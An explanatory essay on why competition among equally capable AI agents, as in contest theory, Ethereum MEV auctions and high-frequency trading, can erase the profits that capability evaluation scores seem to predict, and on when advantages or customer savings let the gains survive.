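# How competition among automated agents can erase the gains that capability evaluations predict

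## From a benchmark score to a sum of money

A capability evaluation, or eval, tests how often or how well an AI system completes set tasks. Developers use evals to compare models, and investors and economists use the scores to guess what AI will be worth. Many of the systems tested are now agents, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Trading bots and language models with access to tools are both agents in this sense.

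An evaluation usually gives one agent a fixed task and records the result, but many ways of making money involve several parties competing for a prize that only one or a few can win. If they all use equally good agents, those agents may be excellent and still earn their owners very little. Anyone who converts a test score into a sum of money is therefore assuming something about how often this happens, even if they don't realize it.

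### Two ways of scoring an agent

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on work that employers pay for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The full set holds 1,320 tasks, according to Arora (2025, *GDPVAL*), and OpenAI has released 220 of them. Each task produces something a client or manager could use, such as a spreadsheet or memo. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model does at least as well, so 50% would be parity. By December 2025, Arora was examining a score of 70.9%.

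More recent results tend to rank models against each other. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version, GDPval-AA v2, and reports scores in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower simply because it did less work on each task.

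METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, scores agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are several times as fast as humans on the tasks they complete.

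To get the number, METR first pays skilled engineers to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite that METR used until late 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software, with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of them no usable human time existed and METR substituted an expert's value, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain. METR then runs the agent on every task several times and fits a curve:

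log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). For the same update, METR also tested the models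 on work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evals that models designed for them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on eval design within a year.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks,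 so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Four steps to a forecast

Neither score is in dollars. (Some evals do report dollars earned, often with a single agent playing alone.) To get from a score to what an agent's owner will earn, a forecaster needs something like this:

earnings = success rate × value per task × number of tasks × share of the value the owner keeps

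Running costs are then subtracted. Forecasts of AI's effect on a whole economy are more elaborate, but they also need a value for each of the four terms.

The success rate comes from the eval, discounted for the differences between the test and the job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and most paid work has neither quality. Success also varies between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If the failures are concentrated in the more valuable tasks, multiplying the average success rate by the average value gives too high an estimate.

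*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers evidence on how large the discount should be. It compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matched models and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, because the benchmark-based horizons were converted from a different capability index and staff may give agents tasks that nobody could do as described. Even after correcting for these problems, a large gap would probably remain.

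The natural estimate of a task's value is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. A time horizon is easy to convert this way, so an eight-hour task at $60 an hour becomes $480. That figure may be too high, because METR warns that its human times probably overstate what a professional would need. The people it hires have much less context for each task than someone already in the job. GDPval has a different problem, which is that a grader's preference for one memo over another has no price. Patwardhan and colleagues do analyse savings, but for models working with human oversight, which also costs money.

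The number of tasks depends on how much of the economy the eval represents. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* summarises research in which Zora Z. Wang and colleagues matched more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's descriptions of jobs. GDPval covered more computer-based work activities than any other single benchmark, but still only 47.8% of them. Management, with a US wage bill of about $1.3 trillion, accounted for 676 of the matched examples. Computing and mathematical jobs accounted for 8,622, although their wage bill is less than half as large.

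People also have to give the tasks to the models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compared a model's gains on GDPval with the growth in business use of frontier models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The gains therefore account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments, a correlation of that size would appear by chance fairly often. This is weak evidence that scores predict use, and more use does not necessarily bring more income.

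A forecaster could estimate all three of these terms better by testing messier tasks, checking prices, and sampling more occupations. The share that the owner keeps is harder to estimate because it depends on what everybody else does, which a test of one agent doesn't measure. Forecasters usually hold that share fixed while the success rate rises, so they assume that nothing else changes as the agent improves.

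A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose an opportunity is worth $100 to whoever takes it, and an agent spots it half the time. Working alone, the agent earns $50 on average. Improve it until it spots nine in ten, and it earns $90, a rise of 80%. Now let ten owners run the same agent. Each copy spots the opportunity independently of the others, and chance picks the winner among those that do. With n agents, a success rate of p and a prize of V, each owner can expect

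V × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

This comes to $9.99 at the lower success rate and $10.00 at the higher one. The improvement that was worth $40 to a lone owner is worth one cent to each of ten owners, even before any of them spends anything on getting ahead of the others.

### Making something and winning something

Competition erases the gains in this example because the prize existed before the agents arrived and did not grow when they improved. Much other work creates value that did not exist before. Suppose a fault in an online shop's checkout page costs it $500 of sales a day, and an agent fixes it. If another agent is fixing a different shop's checkout at the same time, neither takes anything from the other.

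Arbitrage means buying something at a low price in one place and immediately selling it at a higher price in another. If a token trades at $2,000 on one exchange and $2,010 on another, a bot can make $10 before fees by buying on the first and selling on the second. The trade closes the price gap, so the next bot can't profit from it. If the first bot had been switched off, the second would have made the same $10 a moment later.

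Private gain is what an agent's owner earns from using it, after costs. It can differ from social value, which is the gain to everyone together after subtracting the resources used. The arbitrage has some social value because it gives traders on both exchanges a more accurate price. But the winning bot only made the price accurate a fraction of a second sooner than it would have been anyway, which is hard to value at anything near $10. With the checkout fix, social value can exceed private gain. A programmer who publishes the fix for free earns nothing from it but helps every shop that runs the same software. And if agents push the price of such fixes below $500, the sellers lose income, but the shops get working checkouts and keep more of their money.

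Many jobs both create value and take it from competitors. GDPval's occupations include real estate sales agents, and a better brochure tells buyers more about a house. It also draws some buyers away from other houses, and if every house gets a better brochure, that part of the benefit cancels out. A grader who compares two brochures side by side cannot see this. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose domains where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, including quantitative trading, chip design and biology. A firm can make a lot of money in any of the three, but in trading, a good part of its profit may be money that a slightly slower rival would have made.

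### Two markets where the agents already compete

Most of the evidence on what happens when capable agents compete for the same prize comes from two markets where programs have competed with each other for years. Most of these programs are fast and built for narrow tasks, and few resemble a language model. They are useful to study because they leave detailed records of who won and, in many cases, who paid whom.

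Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. It grows by one block of transactions about every twelve seconds. Some programs on Ethereum act as exchanges. Each holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price from the ratio between them, so a large purchase from one pool moves its price away from the price in other pools. The first trader to get a transaction in after the large purchase can profit from this difference, which is called arbitrage. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter the next block and in what order.

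Three parties share the proceeds. A searcher runs a bot that looks for such openings. When the bot finds a gap worth, say, $100, it writes a single transaction that buys in one pool and sells in the other, and that cancels itself if either half fails. The searcher sends this to a builder, a firm that assembles transactions into a complete block, and attaches a payment for including it. Other searchers have probably seen the same gap, and only one of their transactions can profit from it, so the builder has reason to pick the one that pays most. Suppose the winning searcher offers $80. Builders also compete to have their own block added to the chain next, so the builder offers a payment to the validator, the party whose turn it is to add a block. The validator normally takes the highest offer. If the builder passes on $70 of the $80, it keeps $10 and the searcher keeps $20, less the network's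 transaction fee and the cost of running the bot. These amounts are invented, and the real split depends on how much searchers and builders have to bid.

High-frequency trading is automated trading on ordinary stock and futures exchanges that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Much of it is market making, in which a firm's computers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the firm earns the difference when other people trade at both. A market maker that reacts slowly can lose money. When news raises the price of a stock index future in Chicago, offers to sell the matching shares in New Jersey remain for an instant at the old price, and a fast trader can buy at that price before the market maker withdraws the offer. This is called latency arbitrage. The market maker races to cancel while several other firms race to buy. Because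 the exchange handles messages in order of arrival, a firm that comes second by a millionth of a second may get nothing.

Searchers compete largely through how much they offer to pay, and high-frequency traders largely through how much they spend on speed, including microwave links and specialised chips. In both markets, an owner can expect to earn more if their bot improves and their rivals' bots don't. General-purpose AI rarely gives one owner this advantage, because a developer that releases a better model usually sells it to all the competitors in the same week. The question is therefore when a higher score for every agent raises what any of them earns.

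## The case that competition erases the gain

The competition among the ten owners, whose better agents earned them one extra cent each, was fairly mild because the winner still kept the whole $100. In many real markets, the owners also bid against each other or spend money to get ahead. Economists have studied such spending since the 1960s, mainly in lobbying for monopolies and import licences. In their models, equally matched rivals together often spend most of the prize's value trying to win it, and sometimes all of it.

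### When two agents find the same thing

Suppose the agents that find the prize have to bid for it. An agent that finds it alone can have it for almost nothing. If two agents find it and it is worth $100 to both, each has a reason to raise its offer as long as the other's is below $100, so the winner pays about $100 and keeps nothing. With n agents that each find a prize of V independently with probability p, each owner can expect

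V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that this agent finds it and all the others miss it. The average is the same if the bids are sealed and no agent knows whether it has company. It then has to offer something even when it is alone, but it sometimes wins for less than $100 when it isn't.

With two agents and a $100 prize, each owner expects $25 at a success rate of 50% and only $9 at 90%. The agents are more useful in one sense at the higher rate, since at least one finds the prize 99% of the time instead of 75%. But the party that takes the bids gets more than the whole benefit, because its expected income rises from $25 to $81.

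The owners would be better off if neither had improved its agent, but each has a reason to do it:

| Success rates | Owner A expects | Owner B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both 50% | $25 | $25 |
| A 90%, B 50% | $45 | $5 |
| Both 90% | $9 | $9 |

A gains $20 by upgrading if B keeps the old agent, and $4 if B upgrades too. Both therefore upgrade, and both end up poorer than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a bad joint result. Both would still buy the better agent if its developer charged each of them up to $4 per prize.

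When all the agents improve together, each owner's expected profit rises until the success rate p reaches 1/n, then falls. For ten owners, the peak is $3.87, at a success rate of 10%. At 50% they expect about ten cents each, and at 90% practically nothing. METR's best-known measure describes tasks that an agent completes half the time, and a 50% success rate is already at or past the peak for any number of rivals. If those tasks were prizes of this kind, further progress by everyone would lower everyone's profit.

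These formulas assume that each agent succeeds or fails independently of the others. Agents that run on the same language model have the same training, so they probably overlook many of the same things. In the extreme case, ten identical agents find exactly the same prizes. If chance picks the winner, each owner then expects $5 at a success rate of 50% and $9 at 90%. That is less than the $10 or so they could expect with independent agents, but the higher success rate still raises their expected winnings by the full 80%, because the ten agents together now find prizes that all of them used to miss. If the agents bid against each other, none is ever the only one to find a prize, so the owners expect nothing at either success rate.

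Real agents would fall between identical and independent behavior. If two agents behave identically for half of the prizes and independently for the rest, the $25 and $9 fall to $12.50 and $4.50. An owner could therefore earn more from an agent with an ordinary score that looks in unusual places than from a high-scoring one that finds what other agents find.

### Spending before the winner is known

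Economists call a situation a contest when several parties spend resources to win a prize that only one or a few can have. A company that lobbies for a licence, or a trading firm that builds a faster network, can't recover what it spent if it loses, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction keeps its money. The prize is often a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep someone in an activity. Rent dissipation occurs when what the competitors spend or bid to win the rent offsets the income they would gain from it.

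The economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea to explain why monopolies seemed to do so little harm. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls two estimates that put the loss in the United States at less than a tenth of one per cent of national output. He thought protected firms' profits might be low because they had paid for their protection, whereas another explanation was that they had become careless about costs. In his example, a firm invests $99 to force out its competitors and make a monopoly profit of $100, so proper accounts show a profit of $1. Three journals rejected the article before it was published in 1967. Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent-seeking" in a 1974 paper on import restrictions.

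Tullock's article also discussed theft, in which a thief invests in taking things and a potential victim invests in keeping them. Latency arbitrage is legal, but it similarly leads both sides to spend money, as market makers and the firms trying to trade against their outdated quotes both pay for speed.

The $99 in Tullock's example is a number he chose. Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974) gives a reason why spending should come close to the value of the prize. If anyone can try to become a monopolist, firms will keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to their expected profit. Posner imagines ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. If they care only about the average result, each spends $100,000. One firm comes out $900,000 ahead and the other nine lose everything they spent. Together, the ten have spent $1 million,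 the full value of the monopoly.

Posner suggests that economists had missed most of the cost of seeking monopolies because it lay in failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns. Anyone who looked only at the winner's accounts would therefore overestimate how profitable it is to seek a monopoly. Estimates of what trading agents earn could be biased in the same way, since the owners of unprofitable bots tend to switch them off without telling anyone.

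Posner's best real example is the American airline industry, where regulators kept fares high and limited competition on price. He collected estimates that fares were about 66% above the competitive level on average. The airlines competed on service instead, which raised their costs, and their profit statements and share prices suggested they earned no more than a normal return. This is fairly good evidence that firms can compete away a large rent without cutting prices, although passengers got some value from the extra service.

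### How much equal rivals spend

In 1980 Tullock proposed a model that gives the amount of spending exactly. Each contender's chance of winning equals its share of what everyone spends, as if every dollar bought one ticket in a lottery. If contender i spends xᵢ, and all of them together spend X, then

expected profit = V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

A contender should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so it stops when

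V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1

If all n contenders are alike, X is n times what each one spends. Substituting this gives

spending per contender = (n − 1)V / n²

expected profit per contender = V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

When two contenders compete for a $100 prize, each spends $25 and keeps $25 on average. With ten contenders, each spends $9 and keeps $1 on average, and the total lost to spending rises from $50 to $90.

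If a new AI model halves the cost of effort for every contender, their profits stay the same. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón shows that when effort costs c per unit, each of n contenders for a prize worth V buys (n − 1)V/(n²c) units. Halving c therefore doubles the number of units and leaves total spending unchanged. Each of the ten contenders now buys 18 units at 50 cents instead of nine at $1, so each still spends $9, wins one time in ten and keeps $1 on average. An eval that measured work done per dollar would correctly show that the agents had become twice as good, but their owners would earn no more. The result would be different if only one contender had the cheaper model.

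Contests also differ in how much depends on luck. Corchón covers this by raising each contender's effort to a power ε before calculating its share. For values of ε between zero and one, the expected profit is

V × [n − ε(n − 1)] / n²

When ε is 0, effort makes no difference, so nobody spends anything and ten contenders expect $10 each. They expect $5.50 each when ε is 0.5, and $1 when it is 1. If better agents made results depend more on the quality of the work and less on chance, they would therefore reduce the profits of everyone who used them.

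### What happens when anyone can join

Even the remaining $1 would attract newcomers. Suppose it costs a fixed amount F to take part at all, perhaps for data and a connection to the exchange. New contenders gain by joining as long as V/n² is more than F, so the number settles at

n = √(V/F)

If F is $4, there is room for five contenders. Each pays $4 to enter, spends another $16 trying to win, and gets back $20 on average. Together they spend the whole $100. If better software cuts the cost of entry to $1, the number of contenders doubles to ten. Each pays $1 to enter and $9 to compete, gets back $10 on average, and still makes no profit.

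A little profit can remain because the number of contenders has to be whole. At an entry cost of $3, five contenders keep $1 each after paying it, because a sixth would make all six lose money. Corchón's version of free entry replaces the fixed cost with the income people could earn from productive work. People join the contest until it pays no better than that work, so the contenders still earn a living.

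Limiting the number of contenders would not necessarily protect the profit. In *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison try to explain that number instead of assuming it. They point out that if whoever awards the prize decided how many could compete, people would spend money on influencing the decision. Similarly, if an exchange sold a fixed number of the fastest connections, traders could bid up the price until most of the advantage was gone.

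### When the biggest spender always wins

In Tullock's contest, a contender that spends slightly less than its rivals has a slightly smaller chance of winning. In some other contests, including the races between high-frequency traders, spending slightly less reduces that chance much more. In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, Hillman and Samet (1987) analyse an all-pay auction, in which the contender that spends the most always wins and nobody gets their money back.

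No fixed amount is a good choice in such a contest. If a rival always spends $60 on a $100 prize, it is easy to beat with $61. If the rival always spends $100, the best response is to stay out, but then the rival could have won with $1. The contenders have to be unpredictable, and Hillman and Samet found the only pattern that works when all of them behave alike. The probability that a contender spends x or less must be

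(x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

To see why, suppose someone spends x. They win if all n − 1 rivals spend less, which happens with probability x/V. On average they therefore get back V × x/V = x, which is what they spent. Every amount between zero and V gives an expected profit of zero, so nobody can do better by spending a different amount.

With two contenders, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $100. They spend $50 each on average, which together equals the value of the prize, though the total in any one contest can be anywhere from zero to $200. On average, the winner comes out about $33 ahead and the loser about $33 behind, so this contest also looks profitable to someone who studies only winners. With ten contenders, average spending falls to $10 each, but half the time a contender spends less than 20 cents.

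Two contenders in Tullock's contest keep $25 each, and it takes many contenders to use up most of the prize. In an all-pay auction, two equal contenders are enough to use up all of it. So in markets where the slightly better contender always wins, a single equally good rival could remove the profit.

Hillman and Samet qualify this in two ways. First, if competing requires a minimum outlay, contenders sometimes stay out. With two contenders and a minimum of $20, each stays out a fifth of the time, and their average total spending falls to $96. They still make no profit on average, because there is a 4% chance that nobody competes and the prize goes unclaimed. Second, contenders who dislike risk spend less in total than the prize is worth, which leaves them some profit on average. Risk aversion probably matters more for a firm deciding whether to build an expensive network than for the owner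 of a bot that competes for thousands of small prizes, where good and bad luck largely even out.

### A limit on what searchers can keep

In *Searcher Competition in Block Building*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the money from a block Ethereum's searchers could keep, regardless of the bidding rules. They used what game theorists call the core, the set of ways to divide the money so that no group could earn more by making its own block without the others. They treated the builder and the validator as a single party, which every group needs to make a block.

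The main result is that a searcher can keep at most

(value of the best block with all searchers) − (value of the best block without this one)

Suppose the best possible block is worth $500, and the best one without searcher A's bundle of transactions is worth $480. If A tried to keep $30, everyone else would have $470 to divide, which is less than the $480 they could share by dropping A. So A can keep at most $20.

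If only A finds a $100 opportunity, and it doesn't displace anything else in the block, the limit is $100. If another searcher also finds it and can make just as much from it, the best block without A is worth as much as the best block with A, so the limit is zero. This repeats the sole-finder example without assuming anything about how the auction works. If the other searcher could make only $90, A could keep up to $10.

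The result gives the maximum a searcher can receive, but the searcher may get less. The core always includes a division in which the validator takes everything, even when only one searcher finds each opportunity. Searchers would get exactly their maximum under a payment rule that charges each of them for the value its inclusion takes away from others.

Mamageishvili and colleagues then let each of n searchers find each opportunity independently with probability p. If n is large and exceeds the number of opportunities, and p is above 2 log n / n, every opportunity will almost certainly have at least two finders, and the validator gets all the money. For 125 searchers, the threshold is a success rate of about 8%, so searchers that individually miss most opportunities can still compete away all their profit. If p is closer to 1/n, so that each opportunity has about one finder on average, searchers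 have a reasonable chance of keeping the value.

On Ethereum, 125 addresses placed at least two bundles in blocks over 30 days, and about a third of submitted bundles clashed with another. From these figures, the paper estimates that a searcher finds about 1% of opportunities. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats the third of bundles that clashed as a third of all opportunities, including those that nobody found. If a third of bundles have a competitor, the same model gives a rate of about 0.3%.

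At that rate, each searcher could expect at most about 22 cents per $100 opportunity. If all 125 improved, this would rise to about 30 cents at a success rate of 0.8%, then fall to less than one cent by 5%. So in this model, better bots can increase searchers' earnings, but not by much. The model also assumes that every opportunity is equally difficult. In practice, dozens of bots may see an obvious price gap while only one finds a complicated trade, and an average success rate doesn't show this difference.

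Mamageishvili and colleagues tested the theory on data from MEV-Share, an auction for the right to trade immediately after another user's transaction. Users submit transactions privately, searchers see part of the information, and each interested searcher sends a bundle designed to let them profit from the price change. The winning searcher's payment is split between the user and the validator. The data covered September 2023 to February 2024. For each number of competing bundles, the researchers calculated the median amount that the user and validator received, which gave 110 observations.

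These payments rose with competition. The median payment was about 1.1% higher for each additional bundle, or about 12% higher for ten more. The number of bundles accounted for 34% of the variation in the logarithm of the payment.

The rise in payments with the number of bundles agrees with the theory but does not test it very well. The regression uses the amount searchers paid, not the share of each opportunity they kept. A large opportunity probably attracts more bundles and also produces a larger payment, so the two would rise together even if searchers always kept the same share. The gradual rise is also a little odd, because if all searchers could make the same profit from an opportunity, payments should jump when a second searcher arrives and then stay level. Differences in searchers' costs or information, or in the size of the opportunities, might explain it.

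### What the argument assumes

These models all assume a prize of fixed value, but in many kinds of work the value isn't fixed. Corchón's model also allows for effort that adds to the prize, and a small addition doesn't change the result. Suppose ten contenders compete for $100, and each dollar they spend adds 40 cents to the prize. Each contender now spends $15 instead of $9, and the prize grows to $160. Each expects to receive $16 and still keeps only $1, because the extra value encourages everyone to spend more. The result no longer holds when a dollar of effort adds more than a dollar to the prize, because the work would then be worth doing even without an initial prize, as when an agent repairs a shop's checkout page for much less than the repair is worth.

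The rivals also have to be similar for competition to erase the gain. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, find that when some contenders value the prize less than others, they tend to stay out, and spending remains low compared with the prize. Agents that run on the same model are similar in one important respect, but their owners may have very different data, customers and connections.

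Posner defends the assumption of easy entry by pointing out that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence. Anyone can also rent a language model, but far fewer people can place a computer next to an exchange's. How much easy entry matters depends on the contest. If a small lead decides everything, two equal firms are enough to use up the prize, even if no one else can join. If luck plays a larger part, a small group closed to newcomers may remain quite profitable.

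Finally, the rivals must compete. Two owners whose agents each find a $100 prize 90% of the time expect $9 each if they bid against each other. If they agree to take turns whenever both agents find it, each expects $49.50.

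## The case that the gain survives

Most of the calculations so far gave every owner an equally good agent and counted only what the owners earned. People who expect agents to stay valuable under competition usually object to one of these two choices. Some argue that rivals are rarely equal and that whoever is ahead makes a profit. Others accept that the owners' profits may disappear, but point out that customers then pay less, so the gain goes to them. An investor in a company that uses agents needs the first argument to be right, while the second may be enough for someone forecasting living standards.

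### When one rival is better

Tullock's contest is easy to extend to two rivals with different costs. Player 1 pays c₁ for each unit of effort and player 2 pays c₂, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If they put in x₁ and x₂ units,

player 1's expected profit = V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

Each player adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so

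V × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, which means that player 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). It also means that both players spend the same amount of money, although the one with lower costs gets more effort for it. Subtracting this spending from the expected prize leaves

player 1's expected profit = V × [c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)]²

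With equal costs and a $100 prize, each player expects a profit of $25, as before. If only player 1's cost halves, its chance of winning rises to two in three and its expected profit to $44.44, while player 2's expected profit falls to $11.11. Player 1 keeps the extra $19.44 only until player 2 gets the same cheaper agent, which returns both to $25.

Corchón gives the solution for any number of rivals, and in it a lead matters more when the contest is crowded. Ten equal contenders expect $1 each. If one of them halves its cost, it expects $27.70 and the other nine expect 28 cents each. A 10% cost advantage raises the leader's expected profit from $1 to $3.31. A small disadvantage can also drive a contender out. A third contender facing two rivals that pay $1 per unit of effort stays in until its own cost reaches $2, but an eleventh facing ten such rivals drops out at about $1.11.

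A contender with a big enough lead can even do better by competing than by tossing a coin for the prize. If two owners tossed a coin for the $100 and spent nothing, each would get $50 on average. Corchón's result implies that a contender does better than this by competing if its rival's costs are more than about 2.4 times its own.

In an all-pay auction, where the biggest effort always wins, two rivals who value the prize equally gain nothing on average. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) builds on a result by Hillman and Riley to analyze rivals who value the prize differently. If one contender values it at $100 and the next at $90, the first gains $10 on average and everyone else gains nothing. Adding more contenders who value it at $90 or less doesn't change these averages, because the first contender's gain depends only on the gap to the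 runner-up.

Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in ability has the same effect as a difference in valuation. Suppose both contenders value the prize at $100, but one pays 50 cents per unit of effort and the other pays $1. The weaker contender would never buy more than 100 units. The stronger one could buy 100 units for $50 and be sure of winning, so it can guarantee itself a $50 profit. It usually spends less than $50 and sometimes loses, but its average profit is still $50. The weaker contender stays out half the time and breaks even on average.

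These results depend on a lead that rivals can't copy, at least for a while. An agent that needs half as much computing for the same work gives a firm such a lead only if no other firm has it.

### What a rented model does not provide

Owners of the same model can still differ in what else they own. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why firms that invent something often earn little from it while imitators and customers do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to make money from it, such as a factory or a sales network.

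*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this argument to firms that sell AI for a single industry. Computing power gives them little advantage because anyone can rent it. Private data about the industry gives them more, although other data might serve as a substitute. A firm is most exposed if a customer can get nearly the same result by giving a general model ordinary instructions, and it then needs to own something the customer can't do without.

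For agents that compete for prizes, capital is the simplest example. An agent might find a price gap that would earn $10,000 for a trader with $5 million to invest. The same agent would earn $100 from the same gap for a trader with $50,000. Exclusive access works differently, because it removes rivals. If a broker sends all its customers' orders to one trading firm, that firm's agent has no competition for them, however good other firms' agents are.

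Private data can help an agent even when it doesn't make the agent win more often. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be worth $40 or $160, and only one of two agents can tell which. In Tullock's contest, the uninformed agent spends $22.50 every time. The informed agent spends $7.50 when the prize is small and $37.50 when it is large, which also averages $22.50. The informed agent wins only 44% of the time, so an eval that counted wins would rank it second. But it wins more often when the prize is large, so its expected profit is $32.50, compared with $22.50 for its rival.

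This example follows a general pattern that Einy, Haimanko and colleagues proved for two contenders in *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*. Both spend the same on average, and the informed one wins less than half the time but earns at least as much as its rival. Better information still helps when there are more contenders. *Information Advantage in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) found that it also helps when the cost of effort is uncertain, provided that each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last.

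A lead in data may also grow. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which a firm with more users collects more data, improves its system and attracts even more users. Newcomers can't easily buy or recreate the data. If this happened with trading agents, the firm that handled the most trades would learn the most from them, and its rivals would fall further behind even though they rented the same model.

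Wingate, Burns and Barney doubt that such leads last. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, they argue that rivals will eventually match each advantage a company might hope to have in AI, including money, hardware, talented engineers and private data. They consider data the best protection, but they expect artificial data to improve and models to need fewer examples, so that a rival could catch up using a small, easily obtained dataset.

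The three authors offer predictions, not measurements, and some of them would take years to come true. A trading firm could make a lot of money in the meantime. They also don't claim that all companies will end up equal. In their example, several firms build AI therapists on similar models, and the lasting advantage goes to firms that invest in something besides the AI, such as business relationships that give access to patients or a network of customers who recommend the service. That is close to Teece's argument, since the profit again goes to the owner of something other than the AI.

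A firm that already owns such an asset can also keep more of the gain than one that has to buy it. If a dataset would raise an agent's profits by $1 million, several trading firms may bid for it until the price is close to $1 million. The seller then gets most of the gain, and the firm that buys the dataset gets little. A forecast of what agents will earn for the firms that use them should exclude the seller's share, even though it depends on the agents' capability.

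### When customers get the gain

Suppose that preparing a small company's accounts costs an accounting firm $100, including ordinary wages and a normal return on its investment. Competition keeps the price at about $100. One firm then starts using an agent that cuts its cost to $20. It can charge $99, take customers from its competitors and make $79 on each set of accounts.

Its rivals soon rent the same agent. One charges $90, another drops to $70, and the price keeps falling until it reaches about $20, below which the sellers would lose money. Their extra profit is gone. But each customer who used to pay $100 now saves about $80, and a company that would have paid at most $50 can buy the service for the first time and is about $30 better off.

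The agent is as useful at the end of this example as it was at the start. The accounting firms make no extra profit, and their revenue might fall by up to four fifths if few new customers come, so looking only at the firms would miss the gain. Multiplying the number of jobs by the $80 saving gives roughly the right social value, but that value is not the firms' income. The example assumes that customers compare prices and that sellers don't agree to keep prices high.

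Customers may not keep the whole $80 either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes some goods much cheaper while others, such as land and energy connections, remain scarce. Owners of the scarce goods gain only if people spend less in total on the automated ones. A company that used to buy one service for $100 and now buys two at $20 each has $60 left over, and some of that may go to its landlord in higher rent. If it buys ten, it spends $200 and has less for everything else, so rents may fall. Scarce computing hardware earns a lasting income in this model only if it limits how much people can produce.

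In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2005) tried to measure how much of the returns from innovation firms usually keep as profit. If innovators kept all the savings from a cheaper method, prices would stay the same and profits would rise with productivity. If competition passed on all the savings, prices would fall with costs and profits wouldn't change. Nordhaus derived equations for the cases in between and used them to estimate the profits from innovation for American business outside farming and for major industries.

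In the first version of the study, published in 2004, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year. If an innovation saves the same amount every year forever, and future savings are discounted at 10% a year, a 7% share that shrinks by a fifth each year comes to about 2.3% of the total value, close to his estimate.

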